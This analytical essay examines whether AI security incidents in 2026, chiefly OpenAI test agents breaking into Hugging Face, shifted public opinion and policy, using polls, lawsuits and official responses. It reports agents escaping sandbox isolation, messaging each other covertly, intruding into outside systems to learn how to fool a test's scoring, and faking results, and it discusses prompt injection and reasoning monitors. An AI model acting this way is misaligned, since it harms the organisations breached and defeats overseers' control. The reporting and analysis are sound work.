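The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Fermi 1 and JBS are in the table because they resemble more famous events, but thousands of accidents left so little trace that nobody would think to include them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 out of 1,000 accidents transformed an industry, and that 8 of those 10 did visible harm. Suppose also that 400 of the other 990 did visible harm. Then only 8 of the 408 visibly harmful accidents, or about 2%, transformed an industry, even though looking at the 10 alone would suggest a strong pattern.

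The solution is to start from a full list of events instead of the memorable ones. DeLeo and colleagues did this for disease outbreaks when they compared COVID-19 with others since 1995, counting how often each came up in Congress and in the *New York Times*. Nobody could make such a list for AI breaches yet, because so many go unreported or have no agreed definition. In the invented example, only 2 of the 592 accidents without visible harm led to an industry's transformation. Visible harm made a transformation about six times as likely, but predicting one after every visibly harmful accident would still be wrong about 49 times out of 50.

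## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the response to them

AI agents broke into other organizations' systems several times in 2026. The response is the closest thing yet to a real test of the claim that AI breaches can turn the public against AI. However, most of these incidents were break-ins by AI agents rather than attacks on AI systems, though the attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, was arguably both.

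### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

The attack grew out of a test in which OpenAI measured the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may be impossible. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products. It tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

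According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this isolation had been failing since May. Agents in earlier training runs had found that they could use a shared internal service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and security staff rebuilt it, unintentionally deleting the messages. The people in charge of the repair didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages and get online.

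The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A few others left after writing in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

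OpenAI had first described the attack as a search for the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but they had read the paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would check how they got each code. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the codes they already had would have been enough.

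METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study and had the right to remove non-public information. The three investigators spent six days at the company and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR took no payment for the work and says it stands by its conclusions.

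### From detection to the August reports

Hugging Face, whose monitoring software uses a language model to pick out serious alerts, noticed the intrusion first. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company told the police and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens.

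OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Meanwhile, the agents were still breaking into OpenAI's internal network, where they gained full control of a group of research computers. An alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and on 20 July staff linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes from OpenAI's later account that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

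On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted its part in what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It gave a fuller account at a security conference on 5 August and published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR published its own.

The August reports made OpenAI look careless, but they also made the technology look easier to control than the first headlines had suggested. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the signs the company had missed. OpenAI estimated that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the software wasn't running on these tests. If that estimate is right, OpenAI could have prevented the attack with a tool much like one it already used elsewhere.

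### What the agents took

The agents gained far more access than they used. They collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's code, and had full control of at least one server. But according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to hacking tests. They also read some records of searches. OpenAI reports that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. Neither company reported interrupted service for its customers.

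Gülen (2024), in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, reported an earlier intrusion at Hugging Face, in which somebody got into the part of the site where users run AI apps and may have obtained some of their secrets, such as access tokens. That intrusion may have put customers at more risk than the one in 2026, yet it caused a much smaller political response. The main difference was that the intruder in 2026 was an AI agent.

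Security specialists disagree about how much that difference matters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents' speed and independence were new but their techniques were familiar, and recommends standard defenses such as short-lived credentials and narrow permissions. One of METR's investigators, giving a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

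Both views could be right, because the first is about how to stop such an attack and the second is about what it implies for future models. Slovic's idea that people read an accident as a signal would explain why the theft of five datasets alarmed people who had never heard of Hugging Face. The theft suggested that one of the best-funded AI companies could lose control of its agents for days without noticing.

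### The other break-ins

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Its agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Meta and Google had incidents too, and another involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, which would be before the attack on Hugging Face.

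The totals in news reports cover more than break-ins. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers, but these include agents that faked results or ignored their users' wishes without breaking into anything. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes a larger figure, 80, from California's lawsuit against OpenAI as a count of cyber incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing, not all of which were necessarily attacks.

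The slow disclosures may have damaged trust as much as the break-ins did. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that companies often reported such incidents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI promised to disclose incidents even when it was unsure whether they were significant.

### Developers, employees and customers

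OpenAI's response slowed its model development. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month, moved staff to security work, and started monitoring the written reasoning of its strongest models in all training and tests that involve tools. Anthropic said that month that it had also paused some of its riskier training.

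These measures followed the July break-in, but OpenAI says it was also responding to the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release and thought might be dangerous in the hands of hackers. It began releasing Astra at the start of September, so the pause delayed the company's work but didn't prevent the release.

Later that month, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. The company paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company holding back a product over the kind of problem the break-ins had made public. But OpenAI acted on its own tests, and there is no evidence that customers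 had asked it to.

Some employees of AI companies signed an open letter. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a wider "public reckoning" over insiders' claims that AI is developing too fast and threatens humanity. The break-ins gave those insiders a vivid example, but their protests had begun earlier. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter about AI's risks in June 2024, and the heads of the leading companies had signed the statement on extinction a year before that.

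Customers have mostly kept using AI. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. In August, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. By late September, Axios put the figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources.

Some customers may have left even though revenue rose, because new customers can make up for the loss of old ones, and revenue might have risen faster without the break-ins. But a large boycott would probably have shown up in the revenue figures. Customers also had little practical reason to leave, since OpenAI says the July attack didn't affect their data or how its products worked. The customers of Equifax and Facebook stayed after incidents that affected them much more directly.

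### Governments

Governments responded more strongly than customers did, but some of the measures that journalists connect with the break-ins were already under way.

| Measure | Date | Under way before the July attack became public? |
|---|---|---|
| California's law on frontier models | signed September 2025 | yes |
| State lawsuits over chatbots' effects on users | from June 2026 | yes |
| US order on voluntary testing of new models | June 2026 | yes |
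| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into AI companies | confirmed 30 September 2026 | yes, according to Axios |
| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | September 2026 | no |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September 2026 | no |
| President Trump's AI task force | established 4 October 2026 | no |
| California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack | 16 November 2026 | no |

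Before the break-ins, California's law already required the developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the state. The break-ins may make officials enforce it more eagerly. The FTC inquiry became public in the middle of the alarm and looked like a reaction to it. Hawley opened his inquiry in response to the Hugging Face attack. Australia also held a hearing.

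#### The states

State attorneys general, who can sue companies on behalf of the public, were already hostile to OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General, 2026) announced a suit on 1 June accusing the company of hiding ChatGPT's dangers, including from children. By November at least eight states were suing over similar harms.

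The July attack gave the states a new complaint. Fifteen of them demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said in her announcement that AI can be "a powerful tool for good" if people use it safely. She was angry at OpenAI for managing a test badly, which is different from wanting less AI.

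In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first state lawsuit specifically about the attacks. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community. He plays down the idea of rogue machines and blames the company's culture. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

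Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $400,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted violations differently, as it might, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which is a bigger threat to the company than the fines. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

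#### The White House

The federal response was more surprising, because President Trump had opposed strict rules for AI. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on one by Bloomberg, says he created the task force after the break-ins had made public concern too great for the administration to ignore. The accord he signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company calls for outside auditors and internal controls. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

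In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said that companies are responsible if their products hack other people's websites and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting of incidents. The emphasis had changed by a meeting on 12 November, where officials urged government agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, hoping that companies would then report more incidents.

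There is a good argument for this. Hugging Face published its account before anyone knew who was responsible, but a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to say as little as possible. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting, partly using what the company itself had reported, and this may have made other developers less willing to be open. On the other hand, companies that don't fear lawsuits may take fewer precautions.

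The same meeting dealt with attacks on banks, power companies and other essential services. Companies in those fields share information about threats under a 2015 law that protects them from some legal risks and was due to expire in December. Letting it lapse might harm security more than many of the new measures would help it.

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. One of the promised controls is meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", an indirect reference to the break-ins. The task force's recommendations are due around the beginning of February.

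So far the federal response consists of inquiries, promises and deadlines, and nothing in it stops a company from releasing a model. That could change in February. But the rules that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack came quickly because a regulator already had the power to issue them, and no federal agency seems to have that power over AI developers.

### The outages of November

On 12 November Microsoft's email and office services failed for nearly a day. The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all takeoffs in the United States for about four and a half hours, the longest such halt since the attacks of September 2001. On 16 November customers of the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments, and on 17 November Apple and the NSA's classified internal network had failures.

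Many people suspected an attack or a rogue AI, with some reason. They had been reading about agent break-ins for four months, and the FBI had just warned that hackers were using an AI tool called ARTEX to automate their attacks. The insurance broker Marsh said its clients had reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, more than twice as many as in the last two weeks of May. There was also a rumour on social media that a worldwide cyberattack on 17 November would empty bank accounts and shut down the internet for three months, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026).

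The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, came close to making the suspicion official. Asked on the day of the flight stoppage whether AI was involved, he said that nobody could rule anything out, according to TheWrap's *Homeland Secretary Assures FAA Crisis Is ‘Not Another 9/11’*. Three days later he told Fox News that he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. But he also said that someone "very smart with tech", whom he didn't name, had told him that "SI" ("super intelligence", the administration's term for AI now) was overwhelming older systems by rewriting its own code. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense to me", according to The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories*.

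He offered no evidence, and a single cause is hard to reconcile with his own statement that the outages were unrelated. As the claim spread, the headline of Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) made a guess by an unnamed acquaintance sound almost like a finding, although the article mentions the technical explanations.

| Organization | Explanation it or US officials gave | Role of AI |
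|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | an old software bug, rerouted traffic and reduced server capacity | Microsoft found none |
| FAA | data overload and a newly installed router | officials denied any; full cause still unclear on 17 November |
| JPMorgan Chase | an internal software bug | none reported |
| Apple | an internal update | none reported |
| NSA | maintenance, including the repair of a software flaw | AI had helped find the flaw |

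The explanation for the flight stoppage was the least satisfactory. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) describes shifting accounts, and four days afterwards the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the root cause was still unclear. The FAA had introduced a new AI system across the country three days before the failure. Officials denied that it played any part, but its recent introduction and the unclear cause are enough for a rumour to persist.

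At least one of the outages had a link to AI. In Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026), Clayton connects the NSA's failure to the repair of a flaw found with AI a month earlier. Senator Mark Warner argued more broadly that AI finds flaws so quickly that organizations have to repair many systems at once, which old systems can't always withstand. AI could plausibly cause outages this way without a hacked model or an out-of-control agent. Staff cuts are another possible cause. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* mentions job losses at several of the affected organizations but says there is no evidence that they led to the failures.

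Hawley said that if it was all a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. How unlikely a coincidence it was depends on which failures we count. Suppose that failures as serious as the worst of these happen independently and once a week on average, which is certainly an overestimate. Six or more would then happen in the same week about once in 32 years. But people added to the list after the alarm had started, and it came to include a fault at United Airlines that delayed about 150 flights. If failures of that size happen three times a week on average, six or more would happen in the same week about four times a year, usually when nobody was looking for a pattern.

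The outages did much more direct harm than any known agent break-in. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights on 13 November, and Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Duffy put the economic cost in the billions of dollars. The agents that broke into Hugging Face read five customer datasets. Yet the Hugging Face attack led to a lawsuit and a Senate inquiry into an AI company, while the White House responded to the flight stoppage by sending in experts and asking Congress for money to modernize air traffic control.

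Blaming AI had little visible effect on policy in the weeks that followed, perhaps because the accusation was so vague. Mullin didn't name a model or a company, so there was nobody to sue or investigate. A false story that named a company's model might do far more damage if the company couldn't quickly disprove it. OpenAI needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face to find out that its own agents were responsible, and an innocent company might need just as long to be sure that its agents weren't.

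## Opinion polls: did the incidents change what people think?

Americans were already much more worried than excited about AI when OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. To find out whether the attack and the later break-ins made them more worried, a pollster has to ask similar people the same question before and after.

Comparing results from different pollsters can be misleading. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24 to 28 September, only 64% said so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The break-ins presumably didn't make people less worried. The lower figure could instead reflect differences between the polls, since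 the two pollsters recruit people in different ways and may have worded the question differently.

### How far opinion had soured before July

The Pew Research Center has the longest useful series of polls. Pew asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists all the results.

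| Dates of interviews | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Nearly all of the change happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when many people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Pew had changed the question after 2021 but used the same wording in both of those polls, so the wording can't explain the 14-point jump. Concern then stayed almost level for three years, although the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

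The publication dates of these polls are misleading. Pew published the June 2026 results in August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face became public, but it had finished the interviews before the attack. Pew also published a larger report in June, based on interviews from 17 to 23 February, according to its questionnaire, *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) highlights that report's finding that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. The break-ins did not cause those negative views.

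Other polls found sharper swings before July. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. In July 2025, 48% said good and 28% said bad. By December the split was nearly even, at 41% and 40%, much as it had been in 2023. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported in March 2026 that Americans' views of AI had soured, even though more of them were using it. The 12-point rise in "bad" answers within five months shows how much opinion can move without a break-in. If a famous incident had fallen between the two Napolitan polls, a pollster would probably have attributed the rise to it.

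The annual Bentley-Gallup survey is harder to use because Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) doesn't give the dates of the 2026 interviews. It reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30, but the rise could have come before or after July. Either way, it only returned the overall share to about its 2023 level of 40%.

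### The Reuters/Ipsos comparison

In early October 2026, 62% of voters said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. This suggests that the break-ins did not change people's views, though the two polls may be less comparable than they seem.

The August 2025 poll covered 4,446 adults, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). GovTech reports that 58% of them feared AI could put the future of humankind at risk, while 20% disagreed. Only about 75% said they were registered to vote. If 62% of those voters had agreed, the overall figure would be 58% only if 46% of the other adults agreed. That is possible, because people who don't vote may be more likely to answer "don't know". But if voters in 2025 thought the same as other adults, the share of voters who agree has since risen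 by four points, to 62%.

The wording may also differ. The October question mentioned AI getting out of control. In August 2025 that was a separate question, and 67% of respondents feared consequences that people would be unable to control.

Even if neither problem matters and the share among voters was 62% in both polls, sampling error could have hidden a change. The margin of error for the difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. We can estimate the August 2025 margin for voters from a similar poll in June 2026, for which Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,531 adults. The margin for the 3,578 registered voters among them was 1.7 points. If the October poll was the size of the regular Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2026, it had about 950 voters and a margin of 3.3 points. The margin for the difference is then √(1.7² + 3.3²), or about 3.7 points.

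A measured change smaller than the 3.7-point margin of error could easily be chance. Because a sample can understate a change as well as exaggerate it, the real change would have to be about 5.3 points, or 1.43 times the margin, for the polls to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Voters in the October poll | Smallest measured change that is unlikely to be chance | Real change that the polls would detect 80% of the time |
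|---|---|---|
| about 950 (regular poll) | 3.7 points | 5.3 points |
| about 3,500 (large poll) | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |

The comparison makes it unlikely that the break-ins raised fear of AI by ten points, but it could have missed a rise of three or four points, which would be several million voters.

The two polls are also far apart. The first was taken in August 2025, eleven months before the attack on Hugging Face, and opinion could have moved one way before July 2026 and back again afterwards. A poll from June 2026 would be a much better starting point.

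The people most likely to be frightened by a break-in may also have been frightened already. The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 in which 61% said AI could threaten civilization. The wording was different again, but about six in ten Americans seem to have agreed with statements of this kind for more than three years. Many of them may have agreed without much thought, in which case a break-in could make the fear stronger, or make people act on it, without changing the percentage.

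### Polls taken after the break-ins

Reuters/Ipsos has also asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a positive or negative effect on society. The share who said negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest so far, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. Only 11% said positive. Among these polls, this series is the best sign that opinion got worse after July, because its earlier readings were all lower.

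The rise is small, though. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and for two polls of that size a difference of less than about four points could be chance. Both the August and September polls came after OpenAI's admission, so the increase between them can't be an immediate reaction to it. *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), an article by the pollster, Ipsos, gives 35% negative and 10% positive but doesn't date the survey. If those figures are from the spring, the total increase was about four points over several months.

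In the week before the September poll, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. In the poll, 69% said they had followed the news about those calls. If opinion did get worse, people may have been reacting more to the warnings than to the break-ins. The two are hard to separate because the people issuing warnings could cite the break-ins.

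The autumn polls were fairly consistent about what people wanted. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. When respondents had to choose, 73% said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. They were also hopeful about AI's contribution to science. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

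According to these results, the public wants more caution, which is a weaker demand than a ban. This attitude might still count as part of a backlash if it lasts and leads to restrictive laws. But distrust of the authorities was widespread before the break-ins. In a mid-May poll (CBS News, 2026), two thirds of Americans already thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately.

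### Jobs, data centres, loss of control and hacking

Hacking ranks near the top when pollsters ask about possible dangers of AI. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October, 73% of Americans said there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fewer saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs (65%), of people losing the ability to make decisions without it (62%), or of human extinction (33%).

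The break-ins don't seem to have put hacking at the top of the list, because people were already worried about security before they could have heard of them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, compared with 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs. The interviews ran from 16 June to 19 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't admit its part until two days after the last interview.

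The ABC question is also about AI as the attacker. It covers break-ins by agents and criminals who use AI, but someone could answer "high risk" without considering that an attacker might hijack the respondent's own AI assistant. Thinking something is likely is also different from worrying about it, since a person may be nearly certain that AI will hack a bank somewhere and still worry more about their job.

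Jobs come up first when people talk about their own lives. In June, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put somebody in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, before he brought up *The Terminator*. When Ipsos explains why Americans are so negative, it mentions jobs, the danger to humanity, and a belief that the economy favours the rich, but not hacking.

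In a British survey from November 2026, 36% of people feared somebody could hack or hijack their AI agent, and 28% feared it could spend their money in the wrong places, according to TechRadar's *You could be responsible for what your AI does*. If an agent broke the law, 40% would hold the company that built it responsible, and only 18% would blame the user. The question didn't mention an attacker, but the answers suggest that many people would blame the developer after a serious hijacking, even if a criminal had planted the instructions.

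The British figures should be treated with some caution. They came from Eskenzi PR, a public relations agency for the cybersecurity industry, whose clients benefit when people worry about hacking. TechRadar gives no sample size, and there is no earlier result to compare with. Even so, 36% is a modest share, given that the question itself suggested the danger.

### Did AI security matter in the November elections?

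Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, less than four months after the attack on Hugging Face. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the last days of the campaign, in which 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as the top issue in deciding their vote, 26% named democratic norms and 13% named immigration. That leaves 13% for all other issues, so few voters can have chosen AI, and even fewer AI security.

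Results like this depend on which answers a poll offers. In August, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults about the country's most important problem and didn't list AI as an answer. Anyone most worried about AI had to choose "other", which 7% of all respondents chose, or a broader category such as the economy and jobs, which 22% chose. Concern about AI could therefore exceed 7%, but the small share choosing "other" doesn't suggest that many people wanted an answer that wasn't listed.

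Data centres were a bigger issue. In the election poll, 42% of registered voters said that limiting their construction was very important or the most important issue. Data centres are noisy, use a lot of electricity and often anger their neighbours. Local candidates can make specific promises about them, but a congressional candidate can't promise much about prompt injection. Opposition to data centres can restrict the AI industry, and it may be the form of backlash that costs developers most, but it has little to do with security.

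*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) suggested before the election that AI might influence the result, and cited a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But people oppose many things that don't decide their vote. It also wasn't clear which party a voter angry about AI should choose. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. Two weeks later, AP-NORC found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI.

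The Democrats then won back Congress, according to Ipsos' *9 questions companies should be asking after the midterms* (2026). With the cost of living so far ahead of every other issue, the result can be explained without AI. AI security could still have mattered in a few close races, in primaries or in donations, and a national poll of voters wouldn't detect that.

### How to separate the breaches from jobs and data centres

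The Annenberg survey offers one way to separate these causes, because it asked the same 1,241 people about both data centres and AI, first in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country didn't rise, and may have fallen slightly, from 42% to 39%. If the survey had asked only about data centres, we might have mistaken a dispute over land and electricity for growing opposition to AI.

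Interviewing the same people twice also makes small changes easier to detect, because differences between samples can't affect the result. In the Annenberg survey, this reduced the uncertainty about how much people's expectations of AI's effect had changed by about a quarter. Annenberg finished its second round just as the news broke, so a third round with the same people and questions would be a very good test. Repeating Pew's question would also help. With about 3,500 people in each poll, a change of 2.5 points or more would be unlikely to be due to chance.

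A change in opinion after the incidents could still have several causes, but its timing could help narrow them down. The break-ins became public on known dates, while the fear of losing work to AI has grown over years. A jump in a weekly poll after 21 July would therefore point to OpenAI's admission, and one in mid-September would point to the warnings from inside the industry.

Comparing counties could also help separate the effect of the break-ins from that of data centres, because news of the break-ins reached the whole country but only some counties have a planned data centre. If opinion of AI worsened only near the planned sites, the sites are the likely cause. A decline of the same size everywhere must have a national cause, though that could be layoffs as easily as hacking.

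Comparing people who had heard of the break-ins with people who hadn't is an unreliable way to measure the effect of the news, because people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of those who used AI often expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of those who never used it. If frequent users also hear more about break-ins, the people who know about them could appear less worried than everyone else, even if the news made all of them more worried than before.

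A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning news articles at random. One group reads about a hijacked AI system, a second about layoffs, a third about a data centre raising electricity bills, and a fourth reads a neutral article about AI. Everyone then answers the same questions about regulation. Because assignment is random, any difference between groups larger than sampling error comes from the articles. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect requires about 1,570 people per group, or roughly 6,300 in total.

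Such an experiment would measure the effect of one more story on people who have already heard many. Someone who read about Hugging Face all summer may not react to another article, even if the original news changed their mind. The experiment would also record what people think a few minutes after reading, but a backlash has to last, so the researchers would need to ask the same people again months later.

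## The arguments for and against the societal-scale label

People who agree on the evidence about AI security breaches can still disagree about whether to call them a societal-scale risk. Using the label means guessing about disasters that haven't happened, and that guess affects what companies and governments do first.

### Shared models

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are well-known critics of AI alarm, but they see a danger in shared models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that when many products rely on one model, attackers can exploit its weaknesses in all of them. They compared this to the spread of worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, among Windows computers in the 2000s. They were arguing against confining powerful models to a few companies, but the point applies wherever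 a few models dominate.

A shared flaw could make a breach much worse without changing the average loss. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million to a hijacked assistant. Their expected losses total $100 million a year. If the risks are independent, about ten companies lose money in a typical year. If one shared flaw exposes them all, they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Statistics from an ordinary year would therefore make the shared flaw look safer than the independent risks.

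For this to happen, the weakness has to be in the model itself, and the attack has to reach many companies before anyone stops it. The first condition is realistic, since attacks that beat the most robust model in Gray Swan's competition often worked on the others too. The second is harder to meet, since Microsoft could repair EchoLeak for all its customers at once. Companies also give the same model different permissions, so a planted sentence that makes one company's assistant pay an invoice may only produce an odd summary at another.

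### Growing permissions

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher quoted in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, argues that any organization connecting powerful agents to sensitive systems without isolating them creates an entry point for catastrophic failure. On this view, the danger grows as companies give agents more to do, even if the models become harder to trick. In a small example, an attack on the coding assistant Cline put an agent with full system access on thousands of machines, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The known harm was slight because the intruder did little with that access.

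Kapoor and Narayanan originally expected companies to choose carefully what an agent may do. They argued that a system has to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This argument is more reassuring about ordinary mistakes than about attacks, because an assistant could handle invoices correctly for two years and then obey the first planted instruction it reads.

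In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They were discussing AI developers, but a small business with no security staff is unlikely to be more careful.

### Does a quiet record mean anything?

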